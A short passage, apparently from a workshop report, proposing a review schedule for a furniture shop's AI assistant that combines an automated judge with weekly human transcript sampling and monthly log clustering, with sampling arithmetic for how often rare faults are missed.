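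Participants also asked how often to review a system, whether to do so on a schedule or after particular events, and how to combine automated checks with human ones. For the furniture shop, a reasonable plan would be to run the judge on every answer, have people read 100 fresh random transcripts and some unusual ones each week, and sort the whole log into groups once a month. The shop should also repeat all three within days of a new model, prompt or returns policy. Regular reviews make up for the small size of each one. A fault that appears in 1% of sessions has a 37% chance of being missed in one review of 100 random transcripts, but less than a 2% chance of being missed in four weekly reviews.
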